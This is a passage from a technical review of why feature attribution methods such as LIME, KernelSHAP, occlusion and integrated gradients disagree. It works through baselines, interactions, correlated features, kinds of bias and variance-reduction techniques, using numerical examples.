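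z2·z3 = p·z2 + p·z3 − p² + (z2 − p)(z3 − p).

The last piece averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every switch, so a least-squares fit leaves it out and the fitted scores are (3, 4p, 4p + 0.5). The score for x2 is 4p because x2 adds 4 to the output only when x3 is on, and x3 is on in a fraction p of the perturbations.

| p | Scores | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (3, 0, 0.5) | x1, x3, x2 |
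| 0.5 | (3, 2, 2.5) | x1, x3, x2 |
| 0.7 | (3, 2.8, 3.3) | x3, x1, x2 |
| 0.9 | (3, 3.6, 4.1) | x3, x2, x1 |
| close to 1 | (3, 4, 4.5) | x3, x2, x1 |

LIME returns the Shapley values at p = 0.5 and the occlusion scores when p is close to 1. Feature x1 loses first place at p = 0.625 and second place at p = 0.75. LIME matches the Shapley values at p = 0.5 because this model has no interactions among more than two features. For a three-way interaction, LIME at p = 0.5 would assign each feature a quarter of the interaction, whereas Shapley values assign each a third.

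LIME's width h controls the same thing, since weighting the perturbations by exp(−D²/h²) effectively sets p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/h²)). A width of 1 gives p ≈ 0.73, which is why LIME's scores at that width were (3, 2.92, 3.42).

Each fit is the best linear model for its own neighbourhood but not for the other. In the neighbourhood with p = 0.9, the model fitted there has a mean squared error of 0.13, while the model fitted at p = 0.5 has an error of 1. In the neighbourhood with p = 0.5, the model fitted at p = 0.9 has an error of 2.69, while the model fitted at p = 0.5 again has an error of 1.

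### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and her co-authors turn this observation into a theorem. Let

d(f, G) = the smallest, over all g in G, of the largest loss that g has anywhere in the input domain.

The distance d(f, G) is zero if f belongs to the simple class G, and it grows as f becomes harder to approximate with any single simple model. For any explanation g* whose loss is at most ε throughout some neighbourhood Z₁, there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

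The proof lets Z₂ be the straight line from x to the input where g* has the largest loss. The largest loss on this line is therefore the largest loss of g* anywhere, which can't be smaller than the largest loss of the best model in G. The argument holds for any type of model, any input domain and any valid loss.

In the worked example, let each feature range between its baseline and its actual value, so that x1 and x3 lie between 0 and 1 and x2 lies between 0 and 4. The best linear model on this box is off by 1 at its worst points, so d(f, G) is 1 under squared error. The gradient's linear model, which has slopes (3, 1, 4.5) and passes through the prediction of 7.5, is almost exact close to the input. At the baseline it gives −4 where the true output is 0, which is its largest error anywhere in the box. The proof's line can therefore run from the input to the baseline. Integrated gradients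 averages the gradient along this same line, so the explanation that is best near the input fails in the neighbourhood that integrated gradients uses.

The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than its name suggests. Han and her co-authors prove that no simple model approximates a complicated one everywhere. This guarantees one point where the approximation is poor, but that point may lie far from the input or describe a case that never occurs. The theorem doesn't give the average loss in the second neighbourhood or predict how far two methods' scores will differ. The proof doesn't use the assumption that g* fits well in Z₁, so the result holds equally for bad explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, goes further and takes the theorem to imply that choosing a method "inevitably introduces bias". But the theorem applies even to an explanation that is exactly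 right for the neighbourhood a user cares about.

They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood. An experiment on the life-expectancy network supports this. They perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, expecting the output to change little if the ranking was good. When they set the features to zero, the cluster containing LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best. When they added normal noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each cluster won the test that used its own kind of perturbation, so the design of the test partly determines which method does best.

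### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and her co-authors propose narrowing the choice with a rule called model recovery. If f is in the simple class, a good method should return f (that is, g* = f) for at least one neighbourhood of the method's type (added noise or on-off switches, for example).

For continuous features and a linear model with weights w, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return w, while the other five methods fail because they return wᵢ·xᵢ. For features that only take the values 0 and 1, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion pass, and methods based on continuous noise don't apply. For discrete features with more than two values, such as counts, none of the eight methods passes, and the recommendation is to design a new one within the framework.

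Switching a continuous feature on and off can miss its effect entirely. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 both at x = 1 (on) and at x = 0 (off), so every on-off method gives the feature a score of 0, even though the output changes as soon as x moves away from 1.

The verdict on linear models is harder to accept because it depends on a view of what a score should be. Koenen and Wright (2024) start from the opposite view in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They hold that ideal scores on a linear model are proportional to each weight times the feature's value, and they call plain gradients unsuitable for measuring individual effects. By their standard, integrated gradients passes and the gradient fails. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, model recovery favours the rates (1.05 and 10), while Koenen and Wright favour the amounts ($105,000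 and $10,000).

Han and her co-authors acknowledge that integrated gradients fails only because of how its loss treats the input, and that it would pass without the final multiplication by xᵢ. So the rule looks more like a choice of units than a test of faithfulness. The rule also concerns models simple enough to need no approximation, whereas the neighbourhood matters most for models that do need one. Within each type of feature, the user still has to choose the neighbourhood. The rule also doesn't settle how to handle a table such as COMPAS, which mixes ages and counts with categories.

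### Interactions and functional decomposition

A second line of research looks at what is inside f. A functional decomposition writes the model as a sum of terms, one for each set of features:

f(x) = constant + single-feature effects + two-way interactions + three-way interactions + …

The constant term is the output with every feature at its baseline. A feature's own effect is the output with only that feature turned on, minus the constant. The interaction between two features is the output with both turned on, minus the constant and their individual effects. Larger sets work the same way.

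In the worked example, the constant is 0 and the single effects are 3, 0 and 0.5. Turning on x2 and x3 together gives 4.5. Their single effects account for 0.5 of that, so their interaction is 4. Every other interaction is zero, and the terms add up to 7.5.

Methods that agree on all these terms can still give different scores, depending on what they do with the 4. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three ways of handling it:

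- A pure effect leaves interactions out, giving (3, 0, 0.5).
- A partial effect divides each interaction equally among its members, as Shapley values do, giving (3, 2, 2.5).
- A full effect credits every member with the whole interaction, as occlusion does, giving (3, 4, 4.5).

LIME's switching probability moves the scores continuously from pure to full effects, because x2 and x3 each receive a share p of the 4.

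Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, compare three methods that use the same data as their baseline. Partial dependence gives pure effects, SHAP gives partial effects, and permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other data points, gives full effects. They prove that all three coincide on an additive model, meaning one without interactions, so if the methods disagree, the model must have interactions. Later proposals therefore look for regions of the data, or groupings of features, that leave few interactions between the features or groups being scored. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, extend the proof to groups such as patches of pixels, where interactions between groups cause the disagreement.

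If f is a sum of functions fᵢ(xᵢ), then occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all give feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ) when they share one fixed baseline b, because the other features don't affect feature i's contribution. The gradient and gradient times input don't match these scores unless the functions are linear, so an additive model doesn't guarantee that all the common methods agree. For f(x) = x1² + 10·x2 at the input (3, 1), the methods that share a zero baseline give (9, 10), the gradient gives (6, 10) and gradient times input gives (18, 10).

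The condition about sharing a baseline matters just as much, because the decomposition changes with the baseline. If the baseline in the worked example is (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0), x3 never changes, x2 adds 4 on its own, and no interaction is left between the baseline and the input. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients then all give (3, 4, 0), so x3 contributes nothing, compared with 2.5 or 4.5 under the original baseline.

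Koenen and Wright found the same effect in a network trained on simulated data, where the outcome was x1 + x2 + x3² + x4 plus noise and x2 had a mean of 2. Integrated gradients gave x2 a large positive score on average with a zero baseline, but x2's scores centred on zero when the baseline was the mean values. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding that, for the same network and image, a zero baseline and a mean baseline can produce scores with opposite signs for most features. They regard this as correct behaviour that becomes a fault only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the scores as the only possible ones.

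*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that every additive decomposition of this general kind corresponds to some way of removing features, and that every way of removing features corresponds to a decomposition. Choosing such a decomposition therefore means choosing how to remove features.

### Correlated features

A single baseline is one way to fill in for absent features. Methods that use a whole dataset can do this in two other ways, and the choice between these two can change the scores even when the model is linear.

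Marginal treatment keeps the known features at their values and draws the absent ones from the data as if the two were unrelated. Conditional treatment draws the absent features only from cases that share the known values. For a set S of known features,

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S].

Marginal and conditional treatment are equivalent when the features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, for a linear model, marginal treatment is also equivalent to using a baseline of average values.

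A hypothetical lender scores each applicant with the formula 3·x1, where x1 is income. The lender also records the value of the applicant's house, x2, but the formula ignores it. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One applicant has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, so the score is 3.

| Known features | Marginal expected score | Conditional expected score |
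|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | 3 | 3 |
| house value | 0 | 4.8 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

The only difference is in the third row. Among people whose house value is 2, the average income is 0.8·2 = 1.6, so the average score is 3·1.6 = 4.8. Marginal treatment averages over everyone's income, whatever their house value, which gives an average score of 0.

With two features, a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over only two orders. Under marginal treatment, income gets 3 and house value gets 0. Under conditional treatment, income adds 3 if it comes first and 3 − 4.8 = −1.8 if it comes second, for an average of 0.6. House value adds 4.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 2.4. Both pairs are exact Shapley values and add up to 3, but the conditional pair ranks house value first, even though the formula never uses it.

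The methods also stop agreeing on additive models when features are correlated. Under conditional treatment, the pure effects are (3, 4.8) and the full effects are (−1.8, 0), although the lender's formula has no product term. Fumagalli and colleagues' general formulas for two correlated normal features give an interaction of −4.8 for this model. This interaction reflects the overlap in the information that income and house value give about the score.

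An auditor asking whether the lender's formula uses house value needs the marginal answer, which is 0. Someone who knows only the house value and wants to guess the score needs the conditional answer. Marginal treatment can feed the model rare combinations, such as a very high income with a very cheap house, where its output may be odd. Conditional treatment requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is rarely available for a large table. Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal treatment by default for tree models on tabular data, and discussing conditional values where the correlation is structural and meaningful. They add that a paper reporting "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the treatment has not specified a definite number.

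*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) combines the two causes. When two methods treat absent features the same way, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions. When they divide interactions the same way but one treats absent features marginally and the other conditionally, the gap depends on the ratio of the conditional to the marginal probabilities, and it is zero if that ratio is 1 everywhere.

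In one example, the model is 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and x4 tends to follow x3. Under marginal treatment, the pure effect of x1 is 0, because 3·x1·x2 averages to 0 over the two values of x2, while its full effect is 3·x1·x2. For x4, marginal treatment gives 2·x4, and conditional treatment adds the expected value of x3 given x4.

Herbinger and colleagues describe disagreement as arising "solely" from these two causes. That is true under their definition, which covers only explanations that remove features and counts a difference as disagreement only if it comes from one of the two causes. The plain gradient doesn't remove features, so its conflict with Shapley values needs a separate explanation, which is that the gradient measures a rate of change while Shapley values measure amounts.

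### Whether different quantities can contradict each other

If methods are designed to measure different things, their scores may differ without contradicting each other. Koenen and Wright argued in 2024 that the disagreement comes mainly from how methods measure effects, and less from differences in quality. Part of their evidence is that on the COMPAS data, different methods' scores for the same feature were highly correlated across defendants, except for plain gradients, even though the methods ranked features differently for individual defendants. A change of baseline can produce this pattern. In a linear model, it adds the same constant to a feature's score for every defendant, which leaves the correlation across defendants at 1 but can reorder the features for each of them.

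Sarpong and Commey put the argument more strongly in 2026. In their view a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a definition of absence, a baseline, a path and a distribution of perturbations. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model". A gradient and a KernelSHAP score measure different things, so agreement would be the surprising result. They propose four steps for anyone who finds a conflict:

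1. Check that both methods explain the same output of the model and score the same units, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features.
3. Measure each method's estimation error by running it again with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no difference.

Many published conflicts would not pass these steps. The correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on images fails at the second step because SmoothGrad has no baseline. Kim's correlation of −0.47 between SHAP and LIME would count only after both methods' settings and LIME's unstable rankings were checked. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports results that fit the argument. For one attack-detection network, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of −0.14,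 while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, set up with the same rule for choosing a reference input, correlated above 0.91 on the same data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared rule, because DeepLIFT and integrated gradients often behave alike anyway. The paper treats the high correlation as evidence of coherent settings, not of correctness.

Two true statements about different quantities don't contradict each other. The occlusion score of 4 for x2 and its Shapley value of 2 are both correct, and they conflict only if someone calls both numbers "the importance of x2".

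But it goes too far in treating the difference as uninformative. Occlusion and Shapley values can share an output, a baseline and a treatment of absent features, and neither has any estimation error in the worked example. They would pass all the checks and count as a substantive disagreement, even though both are computed from the same eight outputs. Their gap of 2 for x2 is half of that feature's interaction with x3, so it also reflects the model. Laberge and colleagues' proof depends on reading disagreement as a sign of interactions. Likewise, a gap between marginal and conditional Shapley values shows that the features depend on one another. Such differences are informative when the user knows which choice produced them. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a visual tool for comparing explanations, argues for using disagreement as a source of insight, but notes that users lack good ways to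 make sense of it.

Laberge and colleagues accept that different methods characterise a model differently, so disagreement is to be expected. But they consider it critical when practitioners must make decisions from the explanations or use them to justify decisions to the people affected. For example, a bank that refuses a loan sends the applicant one letter, and knowing that each method is correct about its own quantity doesn't help the bank decide which reasons to include.

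The decision often determines which quantity to compute. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, recommends describing the task behind an explanation as a decision problem, with a set of actions and an uncertain state of the world that determines how good each action is. If an engineer can remove one feature from the worked model and wants the output to fall as far as possible, occlusion gives the answer, x3. If an accountant has to divide the 7.5 among the features so that the shares add up, occlusion doesn't work, because its scores total 11.5. Explanations seldom come with such a clear task. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in a position paper that explanations rarely influence real work, partly because of unclear problem formulations.

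Even when the purpose of an explanation is clear, more than one comparison can fit it. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may want to be compared with the average applicant or with the average accepted applicant. If her income equals the average for all applicants but is below the average for accepted ones, it contributes nothing in the first comparison and counts against her in the second. Both comparisons address her question, and the bank has to choose one before it calculates any scores.

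## What "bias" means here, and how reducing it might bring agreement

"Bias" can refer to four problems. Estimation bias is an error in the calculation that doesn't average out. Design distortion comes from a choice in the method, such as running the model on inputs unlike any real data. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people. A group accuracy gap exists when explanations describe the model less accurately for some groups than for others. Fixing one problem can leave the other three in place.

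### Four senses of bias

Estimation bias is the part of a method's estimation error that remains after averaging over many runs with the same settings:

estimation bias = average score over many runs − target.

The rest of the error is random variation. To separate it from bias, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained the same prediction 250 times and compared the results with scores from a run long enough to converge. The bias is the distance between the average of the 250 results and the converged scores, and the random part is the spread around that average. KernelSHAP's error was almost entirely random.

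Integrated gradients with 20 points shows the opposite pattern. In the worked example, it gives x2 a score of 2.1 instead of 2. The calculation involves no randomness, so every run has the same error of 0.1. Using more points reduces this error, but repeating the calculation doesn't.

LIME can combine bias with random variation, because it usually penalises large coefficients. Suppose it explains the one-feature model 3·x1 at x1 = 1, with a zero baseline and no intercept, and the penalty adds the square of the coefficient to the total squared error. The score is then 3·S/(S + 1), where S is the number of perturbations that keep x1 switched on. With 10 perturbations per run, the score averages 2.45, however many runs a user makes. With 1,000 perturbations per run, it averages 2.99. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that this pull towards zero can be severe on images, where LIME's default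 width gives most perturbations almost no weight, so the penalty dominates.

Design distortion is a gap between a method's target and the quantity a user wants to know, caused by a choice in the method's design. Exact calculation doesn't remove it. To test for it, a user can check whether the perturbed inputs could occur in real data, then change the suspect design choice and see whether the exact scores change. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's perturbed photographs were about 0.7 times as far from the originals as an all-zero image is, roughly the distance that switching off half the pixels would produce. Sarpong and Commey point out that a model hasn't been trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them are extrapolation.

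For example, a hypothetical lender scores applicants with the formula

3·x1 + 10·max(0, x1 − x2),

where x1 is years in the current job and x2 is total years worked. Nobody has spent longer in one job than in all jobs together, so the second term is zero for every real applicant. Someone with 2 years in her job and 5 years of work scores 6. Occlusion with a zero baseline sets her total years worked to 0 and leaves the 2 years in her job. The formula gives this impossible person 26, so total years worked gets a score of 6 − 26 = −20, although it affects no real applicant. An engineer looking for faults in the formula might want to know about the −20. For the applicant it is a distortion.

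Measuring social bias requires a stated fairness criterion. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) sets out the common ones. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equalised odds requires equal rates across groups among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay a loan. Whether decisions count as biased can depend on the criterion. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in group B. A lender that approves exactly those people satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity.

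Both criteria depend only on outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. They call this procedural bias. An explanation that shows this difference is accurate for both applicants, so unequal explanations don't by themselves mean that explanations are less accurate for one group.

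*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes detecting a group accuracy gap by computing a quality measure for each explanation, averaging it within each group, and applying a hypothesis test to the difference. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two summaries: the largest gap between any group and the overall average, and the mean gap between groups. Suppose a lender makes decisions about equal numbers of men and women, and simple models fitted as explanations reproduce those decisions for 95% of the men and 85% of the women. The overall average is 90%, so the largest gap from the average is 5 percentage points, and the gap between the groups is 10.

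Such errors can make a fair model look unfair. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) considers a simple model trained to imitate the original, and proves that the imitation's demographic parity gap minus the original's equals the difference between the groups' average errors. If the original approves half of each group, but the imitation approves half of the men and 42% of the women, the imitation has an 8-point gap that the original doesn't have. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so an imitation can be inaccurate for women and still approve the same share of them as the original.

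A lender can have any one of the four problems without the others. In the table, groups A and B have the same mix of applicants. In every row except the one on design distortion, the method's target is what the lender wants to know.

| Only problem | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Estimation bias | The formula ignores group membership. Integrated gradients uses 20 points for everyone and misses by the same amounts in both groups. |
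| Design distortion | The formula ignores group membership. Occlusion scores are exact for everyone but rely on impossible applicants. |
| Social bias | The formula deducts 2 points from members of group B. Exact scores report the deduction correctly. |
| Group accuracy gap | The formula ignores group membership. An unbiased sampling method uses 10,000 samples for group A and 100 for group B, so group B's scores are noisier. |

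### The argument from bias to agreement

The case for resolving disagreement by reducing bias rests on four premises:

1. The methods measure the same thing.
2. Bias pushes their scores apart.
3. The bias is removable.
4. Without the bias, the methods agree.

Some of the methods provably measure the same thing, which is the best reason to think that the methods do so in general. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, which averages over a random selection of feature orders, both estimate Shapley values. On an additive model, occlusion, integrated gradients and LIME also share this target if they use one fixed baseline. But other methods have different targets, and even methods that share a name can differ in what they measure. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, note that TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, usually gives different results from the sampling versions.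 They attribute this mainly to TreeSHAP treating absent features conditionally, while the sampling versions typically treat them marginally.

The lender's employment formula shows how bias can make scores differ. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and gradient times input both give (6, 0), occlusion gives (6, −20) and Shapley values give (16, −10). Occlusion and Shapley values both depend on the impossible applicant with no years of work. If removing total years worked meant lowering it only to the number of years in the current job, all four methods would give (6, 0).

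Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found a similar connection in language models. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of words or punctuation marks with random labels, so that no position carried any information about the label. For each of six explanation methods, they recorded where the highest-scoring token fell in the test sequences and measured how far the distribution of these positions was from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on sequences of commas and full stops, the distance was 0.66 for the plain gradient, which favoured the start of the sequence, and 0.16 for integrated gradients. In all six combinations of network and dataset, the method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from uniform. When they measured preferences for particular tokens instead of positions, this was true in four of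 the six.

This is weaker evidence for the premise than six out of six makes it seem. If five methods have nearly uniform distributions and the sixth doesn't, the sixth will be far from both the other five and the uniform distribution, whatever the cause. The cause may also be the network. It could respond strongly to the first token even though this doesn't help it predict random labels, and then a faithful explanation would favour the start. Finally, the distributions pool all the sequences, so two methods could both have perfectly uniform distributions and still pick different tokens in every sequence.

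Whether bias can be removed depends on its kind. There is a strong case that estimation bias can be, since Covert and Lee derived a version of KernelSHAP that is provably unbiased. The original version has no such proof, and Mayer and Wüthrich argue that it can't have one, because randomly selected feature sets sometimes leave the scores undetermined. In the worked example, this happens if every selected set consists of either x1 alone or x2 and x3 together, because the fit then can't separate the effects of x2 and x3. With ten selected sets, a failure of this general kind occurs about once in 20,000 runs.

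Design distortion is harder to remove, because every method needs some perturbations or some rule for handling absent features. Tan and colleagues replace LIME's on-off switches with normal noise, as C-LIME does, and call this sampling unbiased because it doesn't favour a reference input. In the worked example, LIME's target then becomes the gradient. That suits a user who wants to know about small changes, but a user who wants each feature's contribution relative to zero now has a worse answer. Mitigating social bias also requires a choice. Popoola and Sheppard note that when groups differ in their base rates, such as the share who would repay, a model can't satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration together. (Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.)

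A mathematical argument supports the last premise. If two methods estimate the same target and their errors shrink towards zero, their scores must converge. Tan and colleagues confirmed this for LIME and a variant that draws perturbations in proportion to LIME's weights. The two methods' scores grew more alike as the number of samples increased.

But an unbiased method can still have large random errors. Covert and Lee found that their unbiased KernelSHAP varied considerably more between runs than the original, so someone who switches to it to remove bias may see more disagreement. If two features have equal targets, two methods can also rank them in opposite orders however many samples they use, because even a tiny random error decides which one ranks first.

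### Splitting disagreement into targets and errors

For any one feature, let method A's score be its target T_A plus its estimation error e_A, and let method B's score be T_B + e_B. Subtracting gives

A − B = (T_A − T_B) + (e_A − e_B).

The difference between two methods' scores equals the difference between their targets plus the difference between their estimation errors. This follows from the definitions for any model and any two methods that have targets, so it can't show which difference is larger in practice.

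Statisticians make a similar split when they estimate the effect of a treatment. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) divides the total bias into the estimator's statistical bias and the mismatch between the quantity it estimates and the quantity of interest. The researcher in that setting has named a quantity of interest, whereas two explanation methods can have different targets without anyone having said which target matters.

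In the worked example, integrated gradients and Shapley values have the same target for x2. With 20 points, integrated gradients differs from the exact Shapley value by 0.1. All of that difference is estimation error, so using more points will remove it. Occlusion gives x2 a score of 4, which is 1.9 more than the 20-point score. The targets of occlusion and integrated gradients differ by 2, so removing the estimation error increases their disagreement from 1.9 to 2.

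When both methods sample independently, the split also gives their average squared disagreement over many runs:

average of (A − B)² = (T_A − T_B + b_A − b_B)² + V_A + V_B,

where b is a method's estimation bias and V is the variance of its scores between runs. Removing the bias leaves the variances and the target difference. Taking more samples shrinks the variances, and Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the spread of KernelSHAP's estimates falls with the square root of the sample size. Suppose two unbiased methods have targets that differ by 2, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared disagreement is 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.5. Four times as many samples would halve each standard deviation and lower the total to 4.125, but no number of samples could bring it below 4.

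Changing a design choice moves a method's target towards or away from another method's target. In the worked example, Shapley values and occlusion differ by 2 on both x2 and x3. Changing only the Shapley baseline from zero to (0, 0, 1) makes the Shapley scores (3, 4, 0), while occlusion still gives (3, 4, 4.5). This removes the difference on x2 but increases the difference on x3 to 4.5. If both methods use the new baseline, they agree on every feature.

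Closing a group accuracy gap can change either the estimation errors or the targets. Giving group B as many samples as group A reduces estimation errors without changing the targets, while choosing new perturbations that suit group B better changes the targets.

Mitigating social bias replaces the model with a different one, so the target of every explanation method can change at once. This is true even of techniques that only adjust a finished model's outputs. *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021) describes its post-processing as a technique that "alters the model f".

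The methods' new targets may be closer together. If a developer finds that x2 in the worked example is a proxy for group membership and deletes the product x2·x3, the remaining model is 3·x1 + 0.5·x3. The gradient, gradient times input, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients then all give (3, 0, 0.5).

The new targets may also be further apart. Suppose a lender scores applicants with 3·x1, where x1 is income, and corrects for past discrimination by giving extra weight to the income of a disadvantaged group. The new formula is 3·x1 + x1·g, where g is 1 for members of that group and 0 otherwise. For a member with x1 = 1, occlusion and Shapley values both gave (3, 0) for income and group membership under the old formula. Under the new one, occlusion gives (4, 1) and Shapley values give (3.5, 0.5). They differ because the correction added an interaction between income and group membership.

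## Reducing error and distortion in the explanation methods

Developers can reduce estimation error by computing a method's scores more accurately, and reduce design distortion by changing the inputs on which the method runs the model. Neither changes the model. More accurate computation makes methods agree only if they share a target.

### Random variation between runs

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on a random sample of perturbations, so their scores vary from one sample to another. The size of this variation is easiest to calculate for permutation sampling, which averages over random orders of the features. In the worked example, an order in which x2 joins after x3 contributes 4 to x2's average and 0.5 to x3's, and any other order contributes 0 and 4.5. The exact values rank x3 higher, but a run that draws too many orders with x2 after x3 will rank x2 higher.

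| Random orders per run | Runs that rank x2 above x3 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | fewer than 0.01% |

These errors are due entirely to variance. Even with a single order per run, the scores average (3, 2, 2.5) over many runs, so the estimate has no bias to remove.

Some users fix the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. Every run then returns the same scores, but they are no more accurate. If the chosen seed happens to produce a ranking of x2 above x3, every run will repeat that ranking.

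Removing bias from KernelSHAP is the wrong way to reduce its error, because almost all of that error is variance. Covert and Lee compared how many samples the original and their provably unbiased version need to reach the same mean squared error, which includes both bias and variance. The unbiased version needed about 30 times as many samples as the original on a census income dataset and about 1,270 times as many on German Credit.

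### Better samples and exact algorithms

Paired sampling reduces the variance instead. Whenever KernelSHAP draws a set of features, it also runs the model on the complement, the set of all other features. In the worked example, the model outputs 0 when only x2 is kept, which suggests that x2 contributes nothing. The model outputs 3.5 for the complement, x1 and x3, and 7.5 when x2 is added, which suggests that x2 contributes 4. The average of these two estimates is 2, the exact Shapley value.

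Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling is exact for any model without interactions among more than two features. For such a model, permutation sampling needs only one feature order and its reverse. The order x1, x2, x3 gives (3, 0, 4.5), the reverse gives (3, 4, 0.5), and the average is (3, 2, 2.5). KernelSHAP needs enough pairs to determine its linear fit, and two pairs are enough in this example.

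Trained models usually have larger interactions, so pairing reduces the error in their explanations without eliminating it. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions on each of four datasets. On average, the original KernelSHAP needed about 9 times as many samples as the paired version: 12.7 times as many on census income, 7.4 on bank marketing, 13.7 on German Credit and 2.5 on breast cancer genes.

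Choosing the sets differently can also help. KernelSHAP favours sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, it draws a set of one feature 2.8 times as often as a set of five. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) instead makes every set size equally likely, then picks a random set of the chosen size. This method also works with pairing. The paper proves an accuracy guarantee that requires a number of model runs almost proportional to the number of features. The guarantee covers how well the scores fit the model's outputs overall, so two features with nearly equal Shapley values can still swap ranks.

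TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate its scores exactly, without sampling. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the output. A tree with 30 leaves therefore has only 30 possible outputs, however many sets its features form. Because TreeSHAP usually treats absent features conditionally, switching to it from a sampling method can change the target as well as remove the estimation error.

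When sampling is unavoidable, the user has to decide when to stop. Covert and Lee suggest stopping once the largest standard deviation of any score falls below a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap is 1 in the worked example, so the largest standard deviation must fall below 0.01, which would take 40,000 orders with ordinary permutation sampling.

### Intervals around the scores

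Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which add a 95% credible interval to each score from LIME or KernelSHAP. The interval shows how much of the score could be random error. Given the perturbations sampled so far and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the interval contains the value the score estimates. The scores are the same ones LIME or KernelSHAP would return for those perturbations.

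Slack et al. explain the prediction for one COMPAS defendant twice. With 100 perturbations, the intervals overlap so much that it is unclear which feature matters most, but with 2,000, "Female" is clearly the most important. Plain LIME returns contradictory scores for the two sample sizes, with no sign that the scores from 100 perturbations are unreliable.

The intervals were tested on COMPAS, German Credit, handwritten digits and photographs by computing them from 100 perturbations and checking how often they contained the scores from 10,000 perturbations. BayesLIME's intervals contained those scores 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset or image class. BayesSHAP's did so 87.9% to 98.4% of the time, with the lowest figure on COMPAS, so its intervals were sometimes too narrow.

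The same statistics predict how many more perturbations an explanation needs:

additional perturbations = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/z)²] − S.

S is the number of perturbations so far, s² is the linear model's weighted squared error, π̄ is the average weight of a perturbation, and W is how far the interval may extend on either side of the score. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. In the worked example with equal weights, s² and π̄ are both 1. Separating x2's score of 2 from x3's score of 2.5 requires intervals of about ±0.25, for which the formula gives a total of 246 perturbations. On images of the digit 4, the number ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest intervals and from 200 to 20,000 for tighter ones. A sample size that is more than enough for one prediction can therefore be far too small for another.

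Slack and his co-authors also report that the Bayesian versions were 53% more stable on average. This figure measures how much the explanation changes between nearby inputs at the default number of perturbations, not between repeated runs on the same input. Since the scores match LIME's when the perturbations are the same, the gain probably comes from how the team chose perturbations for this test. Their "focused sampling" picks perturbations whose outputs the linear model predicts with least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, it settled after a couple of hundred model runs, while random sampling took over 1,000.

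Credible intervals can also help a user diagnose a disagreement. If LIME gives x2 a score of 2 ± 0.25 and occlusion gives it exactly 4, sampling error probably isn't the cause, so more perturbations probably won't help. The interval shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but the linear model still fits imperfectly. In the worked example, the model's squared error stays at 1 however many perturbations LIME uses.

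### Two methods that do converge

C-LIME and SmoothGrad look very different, since C-LIME works from the model's outputs for noisy copies of the input and SmoothGrad from its gradients at such copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two methods have the same target if they use the same normal noise. For both methods the scores are

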